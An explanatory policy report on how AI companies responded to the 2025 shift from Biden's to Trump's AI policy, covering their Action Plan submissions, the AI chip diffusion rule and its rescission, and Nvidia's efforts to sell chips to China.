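# AI companies' positions on the shift from Biden's to Trump's AI policy

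## The change of policy in January 2025 and what the companies asked for

Joe Biden's main policy on artificial intelligence was Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and soon told his advisers to write a new programme, the AI Action Plan. Before they wrote it, the White House invited public comments, and the large AI companies described what they wanted the government to keep, drop and add.

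Biden's order covered subjects including testing standards, cybersecurity, civil rights and the labour market, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing very large models, initially those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training work, their protection of the model's weights (the trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence. The section did not create a licence or give officials the power to block a release.

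Three days after the revocation, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and get rid of whatever conflicted with this policy. On 6 February, the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It invited responses of up to 15 pages on any AI topic by 15 March.

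Counts of the replies differ. The law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* gives the early figure. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, later removed duplicates and posted 10,068 of them under the heading *Comments Received in Response to* the request. It did not explain why its total was higher. Very few came from the companies that build AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the whole collection and found 16 submissions from large technology firms, against 9,318 from a broad "civil society" group that included private individuals, universities and trade associations.

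### OpenAI: cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, filed a letter on 13 March. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and that the government relieve them of state AI laws in exchange. This relief is legally known as preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

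OpenAI proposed that the government carry out its side of the trade through the Commerce Department, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", the body Commerce had set up under Biden to test advanced AI. The company wanted a single "front door" to the government, where companies could test models on secure federal premises, receive classified intelligence about threats and find an easier path to federal contracts. Officials would also check foreign models for back doors. Companies that joined would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Lehane cited the example of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier-model safety that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024.

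As evidence of the burden, he cited the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. These were only proposals, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out, looking at a similar tally, that not all of the bills put requirements on private companies. The bills also covered AI of every kind, while the preemption OpenAI spelled out concerned frontier-model security. A footnote in the letter conceded that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not deliver the main item on the list by itself. An action plan could at most commit the administration to supporting a bill.

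An organisation of state legislators, which Mintz quoted without naming, disagreed with the premise. It argued that state legislatures had built up "expertise where little existed in government" and had produced bipartisan models for Congress to study. OpenAI would presumably answer that a company has to comply with every state's law at once, and that American states can enforce their rules more easily against American firms than against Chinese ones. Lehane did make the second point.

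Lehane relied even more on competition with China in the section on copyright. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent, and the courts were considering whether it covers the training of AI models. Lehane's legal argument was that models extract patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public, so training creates something new without eroding the works' commercial value. He also argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data whatever American law provided, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose freely downloadable R1 model had appeared that January, had shown that the American lead was narrow. A rule against training on copyrighted works would therefore, in his view, handicap American firms while doing little for creators. If Chinese firms have the data and American firms lack fair use, he wrote,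 "the race for AI is effectively over".

*America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, called it absurd to suggest that America would lose immediately if its companies had to pay for data. (The columnist disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The objection seems right, within limits, because Lehane compared free access with no access, while the rights holders were proposing paid access. He did not estimate what that access would cost. His requests were milder than his rhetoric. He wanted the government to follow the lawsuits and weigh in where it saw "pro-innovation principles" at risk, release more of its own data, and discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms.

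OpenAI supported government action in other areas. It backed tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for data centres, and proposed a transmission-building law on the scale of the 1956 highways act. It also suggested using the Defense Production Act, which Biden had invoked to impose reporting duties, to prioritise data centres' orders for gas turbines and transformers.

### Google: who answers for misuse, and which government tests

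In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed on the same day, Google also asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and a national approach to privacy. It said policymakers had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

Google asked for broader changes on training data than OpenAI did. Besides fair use, it wanted "text-and-data mining exceptions", which let software analyse protected works without a licence. Part of its stated reason was that these exceptions spare developers unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with data holders. It argued that privacy law should likewise exempt publicly available information. Google also asked the government to keep open the procedure that lets companies challenge patents granted in error, because foreign owners of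 bad AI patents could otherwise hold up American developers. It cited a study that put the patent office's error rate for software at nearly 40%.

The request that drew the most criticism was about liability. Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in the life of an AI system should be responsible for that step. It said a model's developer often cannot see how a business customer deploys it, so the deployer is better placed to manage the risk. Google concluded that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", but should have to give their customers documentation. Platformer gave the extreme example of someone using a future version of Gemini, Google's model, to make a novel pathogen, with Google not responsible because it did not know. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the same question had been a big issue in the fight over SB 1047.

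Google's principle works well for a hospital that installs a chatbot badly, but less well for the pathogen. There, the developer may have the control that matters, through what it taught the model, what it trained the model to refuse, and what it found in tests before release. Google would then seem to bear some of the responsibility by its own standard of control.

Google wanted testing to continue and proposed an international norm of "home government" testing for models whose capabilities bear on national security. A developer would work with its own government on narrow, scientifically rigorous assessments, and other countries would accept the results through reciprocal arrangements and let the model into their markets without testing it again. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". An American company would be tested only by the US government, and American tests would matter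 far more because other countries would rely on them. Within the United States, Google wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to lead on voluntary evaluations for major AI risks and on security guidelines.

### Meta: open weights and an order on fair use

Meta had a different concern because it releases its Llama models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Meta calls this "open source", but Platformer pointed out that the Open Source Initiative rejects the label because of the restrictions in Meta's licence. Meta cannot recall the weights once they are public, so some officials and researchers have wondered whether the most capable models should be released this way.

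Meta asked the administration not to put export controls on open models. In its submission, which it gave to Platformer, the company argued that controls would let firms like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Its reasoning was that developers abroad will build on whichever good free model they can get, and that this will be a Chinese model if it is not an American one. Carvão and colleagues, who quote the submission by page, add that Meta urged federal agencies to use open models, including for sensitive national security work, since an agency can run such a model on its own machines. Meta also condemned the "unworkable regulatory environment" that differing state laws would create.

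Platformer replied that Meta had failed to mention that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Free release spreads an American standard to everyone, including China, the rival it is supposed to hold off. Whether this objection defeats Meta's argument depends on how much Llama gave those researchers that a Chinese open model would not have. By early 2025, when R1 was freely available, the difference may have been small.

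Meta had made the same case to the Biden administration. Meta (2024) told the Commerce Department in March 2024 that openness brings "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market", and The Decoder reported that the company also warned that restrictions would let other countries take the lead. Biden's officials were fairly receptive. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes Alan Davidson, then an assistant secretary of commerce, as saying that the report from that consultation recognised the importance of open systems and called for "more active monitoring" of the risks from the largest ones. On open weights, then, Meta was mostly asking Trump not to introduce restrictions that Biden had held back from imposing.

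According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, Meta wanted an executive order to clarify that training on public data is fair use. Courts decide fair use case by case under a statute, so an order could not have bound them, though it could have stated the administration's opinion and directed government lawyers to argue for it.

### The objection from film, music and the press

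More than 400 figures from film and music, including Ben Stiller, Mark Ruffalo and Cynthia Erivo, sent the White House a submission opposing the companies' requests. They wrote that AI companies could use their work by "negotiating appropriate licenses with copyright holders — just as every other industry does". The newspaper chain Alden Global Capital also objected, IAPP reported. Many private citizens seem to have agreed. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 short, hostile comments whose main theme was that AI depends on the theft of creative work.

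The companies' best answer is about scale. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025) argued that frontier models need so much material that licensing it is impractical, and that deals with media companies, however common they become, cannot fill the gap. It added that if American law turned against training, companies could train their models in friendlier countries and then use them in the United States. This is a reason to doubt that a strict rule would protect artists much. But it also conflicts with OpenAI's warning, because the race is not over if American firms can train abroad and sell at home. They would lose some convenience and the domestic location of the work, but these losses, though real, are smaller. The Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention fair use, which Georgetown Law called a surprising snub to the industry.

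### Anthropic: testing, secure laboratories and electricity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google. Anthropic (2025) asked for nothing on copyright or preempting state laws, and did not mention Biden's 2023 order. It based its case on a forecast that AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks might arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It argued that the government would therefore have to prepare within one presidential term.

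Anthropic argued that the government first needed to be able to find out what a model can do. The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements it had signed with developers. It wanted NIST to work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department on tests for national security risks, especially biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it wanted the testers to have classified computing facilities and specialist staff. As evidence, Anthropic said that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic granted that R1 was not itself dangerous in this respect, but it worried about a later, more capable model that refused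 just as rarely.

OpenAI and Google wanted testing to stay voluntary. Anthropic said that if evidence shows that AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It was not asking for that requirement yet, and wanted the government first to acquire the means to judge whether one was needed. One objection is that voluntary testing may never produce the evidence, since a company with something to hide can decline to take part. Anthropic addresses this in its letter only by encouraging companies to disclose more.

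The second request was for secure laboratories. Chip export controls, which Anthropic wanted tightened, are meant to deny rivals the computing power to train a frontier model, but anyone who steals the weights of a finished model has no need to train it. Anthropic therefore proposed channels for sharing threat intelligence between laboratories and spy agencies, faster security clearances, new NIST standards for the physical and digital security of training clusters, and procurement rules that reward companies for better protection.

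The companies hardly differed on energy. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. For comparison, Google cited a projection that global demand from AI data centres would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. To meet its target, Anthropic proposed quicker permits, faster approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land. It warned that without the power, American developers might move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal. PYMNTS reported that Amazon wanted simpler rules for nuclear projects and transmission upgrades, and Microsoft wanted a modern grid.

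### How much of Biden's approach the companies wanted kept

Platformer noted that the companies' submissions rarely used the word "safety". It counted one use in OpenAI's, one in Google's and none in Meta's, and found the word in Anthropic's only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's letter actually uses it three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a passage about international standards, but the word is still rare. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the companies wrote their submissions for the same administration. Platformer thought Anthropic had presented its concerns about AI risk as national security concerns to make them acceptable to the administration.

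The companies changed their wording more than their requests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still wanted federal experts to test whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, which were among the dangers Biden's order had singled out. None of the three asked for compulsory reporting to return. Anthropic came closest, asking the government to find ways to "encourage" companies to share how they develop, test and protect their models, which is roughly the information Biden had required by law. Microsoft also argued that "[p]roperly resourcing NIST is vital", in a passage that Carvão and colleagues quote. The requests for federal testing and NIST funding mattered in March 2025 because Trump officials were reportedly preparing deep cuts at the AI Safety Institute, according to Tech Brew.

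Anthropic also explicitly asked the White House to use Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 and the risk-management framework that accompanied it. It valued them because they let agencies try frontier models and build their own testing. The White House memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, states that it fulfils a directive in Biden's Order 14110, so it fell within the review Trump had ordered of everything done under that order. Google recommended "preserving existing risk-management guidelines" for national security uses of AI without saying whose they were, though its list of their contents closely follows the headings of Biden's framework. In a footnote on government purchasing, Google also cited with approval a 2024 budget office memorandum, M-24-18, one of two that Trump had told officials to rewrite within 60 days.

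## The dispute over Biden's worldwide limits on AI chip exports

Chip exports divided the companies far more than testing or state laws did. A week before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from American firms. Nvidia, which designs the chips, wanted the government to withdraw the rule, while Anthropic, which needs such chips to build Claude, wanted the government to keep and tighten it. Oracle, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI took positions in between.

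### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, extended the licence requirement for these chips to the whole world. According to FR Tracker's copy of the official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials issued the rule because they thought advanced models could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that BIS also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, so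 Trump had to decide whether to enforce it.

BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, fell into a middle tier. *America Last?*, by an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle (Glueck, 2025), put that tier at about 143 countries.

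In the middle tier, only larger purchases needed a licence. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the agency would count licensed chips against a national allocation of computing power. Data-centre operators could instead apply for approved status, and their chips would then not count against the host country's allocation. By Glueck's account, an approved American company could keep no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States, 25% in the middle tier as a whole, and 7% in any one middle-tier country.

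BIS also required licences to export the weights of some models. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes this control as covering closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement. The control did not apply to open-weight models, which suited Meta.

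### What a middle-tier buyer could order without a licence

Anthropic put the limit for small purchases at 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick. The legal text, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), sets the limit at 26,900,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) and does not mention H100s. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,824. Dividing the limit by that number gives almost exactly 1,700.

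The ceiling applied to a company's total purchases in a calendar year. A Polish company that bought 1,000 H100s from one dealer in March would have used about 15.8 million of its 26.9 million units and could buy roughly 700 more chips that year, from any seller. To buy more than that before the count reset on 1 January, it would need a licence or approved status. Setting up subsidiaries would not raise the limit, because BIS counted everything the ultimate parent company received. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

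Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described the exemption differently, warning that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny". A single buyer who did that within a year would have broken the rule. But ten companies with no visible connection could each have bought 1,700 chips, and the check on them was largely their own certification. So the loophole was real, but it depended more on shell companies and false statements than on the size of each order.

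### The companies that wanted the rule withdrawn or loosened

Nvidia rejected the whole rule in January. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" because it would control technology already found in gaming PCs, and that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The exemption for purchases of up to 26.9 million units of processing performance weakens the point about gaming PCs, since households buy far less than that, though sellers would still have had to collect certificates. Finkle offered no alternative way to stop chips reaching China through other countries.

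Oracle was nearly as hostile but made more specific objections. Glueck called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable", though he insisted that the industry did not oppose greater export controls. He pointed out that an operator's foreign limits rose with its total computing power, so a company that installed more chips for video games in America could send more chips abroad. In his view, the danger of having a given number of chips in a country doesn't depend on how many the operator has elsewhere. That would be a good objection if BIS had cared only about danger, but a ratio makes more sense as a way to keep most data centres in America.

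He also divided 25% by 7% and concluded that the middle tier had in effect shrunk to three and a half countries. This is true only if an operator puts the full 7% in each country. It could instead have put 1% of its computing power in each of 25 countries, and buyers could still have used licences or the small-purchase exemption.

Glueck's complaint about security is harder to dismiss. Approved operators had to meet FedRAMP High, a standard for the US government's own data, and Glueck wrote that it requires data centres to be in places under American jurisdiction. If BIS had applied that requirement literally, no foreign data centre could have qualified. Microsoft would have faced the same standard but said in January that it could comply with the rule, so the companies evidently disagreed about how strictly BIS would read the standard. Glueck wanted the government to withdraw the rule and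 start again with a proposal that companies could comment on first.

Microsoft moved closer to Oracle's position on 27 February. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it asked Trump to eliminate the numerical caps and stop placing friendly countries in the middle tier. It wanted to keep the requirement for secure, certified data centres and the restrictions on who could use them, and for Commerce to have enough staff to run the system.

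Microsoft said most of its computing power would stay in the United States anyway, so the 50% limit was probably not its main problem. It was more concerned that customers in places like Poland, where it had just announced a $700 million expansion, no longer trusted that they could buy capacity in later years. Microsoft argued that these customers would look elsewhere and that China would gain ground, as it had in 5G telecommunications. Google complained more narrowly, in its March submission to the White House, that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers.

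OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but change which countries were in them. In the March letter, Lehane proposed opening the top tier to countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose a low risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone the rules exclude). The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of failing to prevent diversion, and they could earn promotion. He asked to end country caps on computing power and was noncommittal about controls on model weights ("if any"). For China, he suggested going beyond the existing rules by extending controls to more chips and the components for making them, and by coordinating global bans on Huawei's chips.

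This would have put countries in the middle tier only for bad conduct, not by default. But a country would build a record of failure only after it had received the chips, which weakens an otherwise attractive idea. Lehane also didn't say who would judge whether a government uses AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens", a test that would be awkward for some of the Gulf states now spending heavily on data centres.

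### Anthropic's case for the rule

Anthropic had asked for tighter chip controls in March. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (RIN 0694-AJ90)* (2025), dated 29 April, urged the administration to keep the diffusion rule and strengthen it. The comment also said that officials should leave the rule and its deadlines in force while making any changes.

The comment asked for three additions:

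- **Agreements between governments.** Middle-tier countries could obtain more chips by signing agreements against smuggling. A country with a high smuggling risk would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It would align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote Chinese use of the chips, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
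- **A lower limit for purchases without a licence.** Anthropic did not name a number. It left that to the committee of departments that reviews foreign buyers.
- **More money for enforcement.** BIS would get more funding, analysts and monitoring.

The comment also supported export restrictions on certain model weights.

Anthropic's main argument was about computing power, or compute. It said that a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the compute used to train it, and that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. It argued that controls would keep China on older chips while American chips improved. Its comment cited a think-tank estimate that by 2027, training on the older chips the rules allowed could cost ten times as much. Anthropic also cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories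 had increased their training compute fivefold each year and Chinese ones threefold. This fits the claim that controls slowed China down, but American chip controls began only in October 2022, so they cannot explain why the growth rates first diverged.

Both sides cited DeepSeek as evidence. Glueck thought its R1 model showed that Chinese developers could do well with weaker chips, and that buyers can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had called the chip embargo a problem and said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results. The two readings are compatible, since more chips can replace better ones but at a higher cost.

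The dispute therefore depends largely on whether China could have made enough chips to supply the countries that America turned away. Microsoft and Oracle assumed that it could. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came off the production line without defects, a figure that had not improved in five years. It also calculated that the newer 910C delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. A manufacturer with those problems would struggle to supply its home market, let alone Poland and India. Anthropic's argument seems stronger for the first few years. Glueck replied that, over a longer period, foreign customers whom America rationed would pay for the expansion of Chinese industry in place of Beijing.

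Anthropic's second argument was that without controls America would lose its data centres as it had lost chip manufacturing. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Foreign governments were offering money and energy to companies that would build on their territory, and because chips and electrical equipment were scarce, a data centre built abroad would take the place of one in America. Anthropic argued that caps would push the investment back to America. Its comment does not discuss its own commercial interest in the caps. Anthropic buys compute, and chips are easier to get in the United States when Nvidia cannot sell them abroad. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the caps because they limited its sales.

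The argument against a pause was that buyers would use the time to stockpile. Anthropic said Chinese firms were already doing so ahead of 15 May, but gave no source for the claim. Its figures were about the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip made for China, for which Chinese firms had placed $16 billion of orders before the government restricted it. Those purchases show that Chinese companies rush to buy before a ban. But because they were legal and direct, they do not show how many chips were passing through the countries that the diffusion rule would have capped.

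### The smuggling evidence and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors "in prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Its footnote for the baby bump cites an article whose title identifies the goods as more than 200 Intel Alder Lake CPUs, which are ordinary personal computer processors that aren't used to train frontier models.

The comment also described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company from August 2020 to August 2023. That comes to about $226 a chip. An H100 cost around $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, roughly a hundred times as much, so these cannot have been advanced AI chips either. The case shows that a company in a third country can move restricted goods for three years, but it is little evidence of how much AI computing power China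 obtained that way.

The Singapore case is much better evidence. Prosecutors there were pursuing a $390 million fraud case over servers, and Anthropic wrote that they alleged a scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Anthropic also cited a report in *The Information* that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. Singapore was in the middle tier, and a worldwide licence requirement might catch this kind of trade. The case gives weaker support for Anthropic's lower threshold. A scheme of that size is nearly ten times the $40 million exemption, so its organisers would already have needed a licence, unless they split the purchases among about ten buyers or spread them over several years.

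Nvidia responded publicly around 1 May. A spokesperson said that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics travelling in baby bumps or alongside live lobsters. Anthropic had invited this response by putting its weakest examples first. But Nvidia did not address the case of people who can order whole servers through a company in Singapore and have no need to hide them on their bodies.

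### The rescission and the rule of November 2026

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. The department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", said it would stymie American innovation, and promised a "much simpler rule", as quoted by Jenner & Block. The same day, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

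The announcement was legally just a press release. It told enforcement staff not to apply the diffusion rule, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In one version of the release, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and in another it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the release was enough. Commerce argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. A year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final.

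The replacement took much longer than the press release implied. BIS sent a draft for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). As of June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) had found no replacement.

BIS put a new interim final rule into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Investment writer Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the country caps and the exemption for small purchases among the other deletions.

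The new rule has no worldwide tiers. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that they would be diverted, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The rule is closer to OpenAI's idea of singling out risky countries than to Biden's default limits. It also gives American cloud companies most of the freedom that Microsoft and Oracle wanted.

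The rule also covers remote access to chips, which earlier controls had largely left open. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, so a Chinese company could use restricted chips in a data centre outside China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Anthropic had wanted governments to deal with remote access through the agreements it had proposed. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

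## Nvidia's campaign to keep selling AI chips to China

Several companies, including OpenAI, disliked the diffusion rule's worldwide caps but supported strict controls on China. Nvidia had much more to lose from those controls because China supplied 17% of its revenue at the start of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Over the next two years, Nvidia twice persuaded the Trump administration to reopen the Chinese market, but it sold far less there than it had hoped.

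### The H20 and the April 2025 ban

In 2024, Nvidia introduced the H20, a chip for China that stayed within American limits on how powerful chips sold there could be. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic called this a loophole and asked the administration to close it. Anthropic granted that the H20 was worse than the H100 at initial training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But the H20 has a lot of memory and is very good at generating text.

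Newer training methods depend on that ability. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts, so a chip that does poorly in the first stage of training can still be valuable in the second. Some also claimed that Chinese companies were already training on H20s. One group, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, wrote that Tencent had installed H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and that this very probably broke the American rules on chips for supercomputers.

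According to WFDD's *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China*, the Trump administration changed course after NPR reported that Nvidia would be free to keep selling chips there. On 9 April 2025, officials told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or interconnect speeds, to China. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. Their stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. Biden had not restricted H20 exports, so Trump's first decision about chips for China was stricter than Biden's policy.

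### Licences in exchange for a share of the revenue

The administration lifted the ban in mid-July, after about three months, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the news in Beijing. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their chip sales to China in exchange for licences. ABC 17 News called the deal an "unprecedented quid pro quo" and said it followed a meeting between Huang and Trump. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

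The deal brought in no money at first. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 27 August that some Chinese customers had licences but that the company had not shipped any H20s under them. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call, she said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. She thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased.

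Nvidia also faced obstacles from Beijing. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips, meaning that someone might track them or turn them off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had back doors. China then restricted imports of Nvidia hardware. By December, Huang was saying that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, as quoted in Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*.

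### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee. AMD received the same terms for its MI325X, according to JD Supra. Trump did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, although Kress had said in August that the company was asking to sell them.

The legal terms came on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now promised to judge each application individually if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000, about a third above the H100's, and moved data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter had to certify several things:

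- **American customers come first.** The exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **A cap on volume.** Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Screening.** The Chinese buyer would check its own customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.
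- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory would test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The cap rose with American demand, so if American firms bought 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could seek licences to send China 300,000. The rule covered only chips already on sale in the United States, which gave Nvidia little reason to design another chip solely for China. It also applied only to buyers located in China. A Chinese company could apply on easier terms to install H200s in Beijing, but it still faced a presumption of refusal if it wanted them for a data centre in Malaysia, probably because BIS worried about diversion.

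Trump described the 25% payment as a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Tariffs normally apply to imports, but the testing requirement seems to make one workable here. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the administration also raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

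It was unclear at first whether China wanted the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" them, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Some Chinese companies later bought them. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. That was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, despite having government approval for them. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B,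 up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Huang's argument and Anthropic's reply

Huang argues that a ban leads Chinese companies to buy their AI chips from Huawei instead. Without its strongest competitor at home, he says, Huawei earns the money to improve its chips and eventually sells them in other countries. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", he told investors in 2025 (quoted in ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

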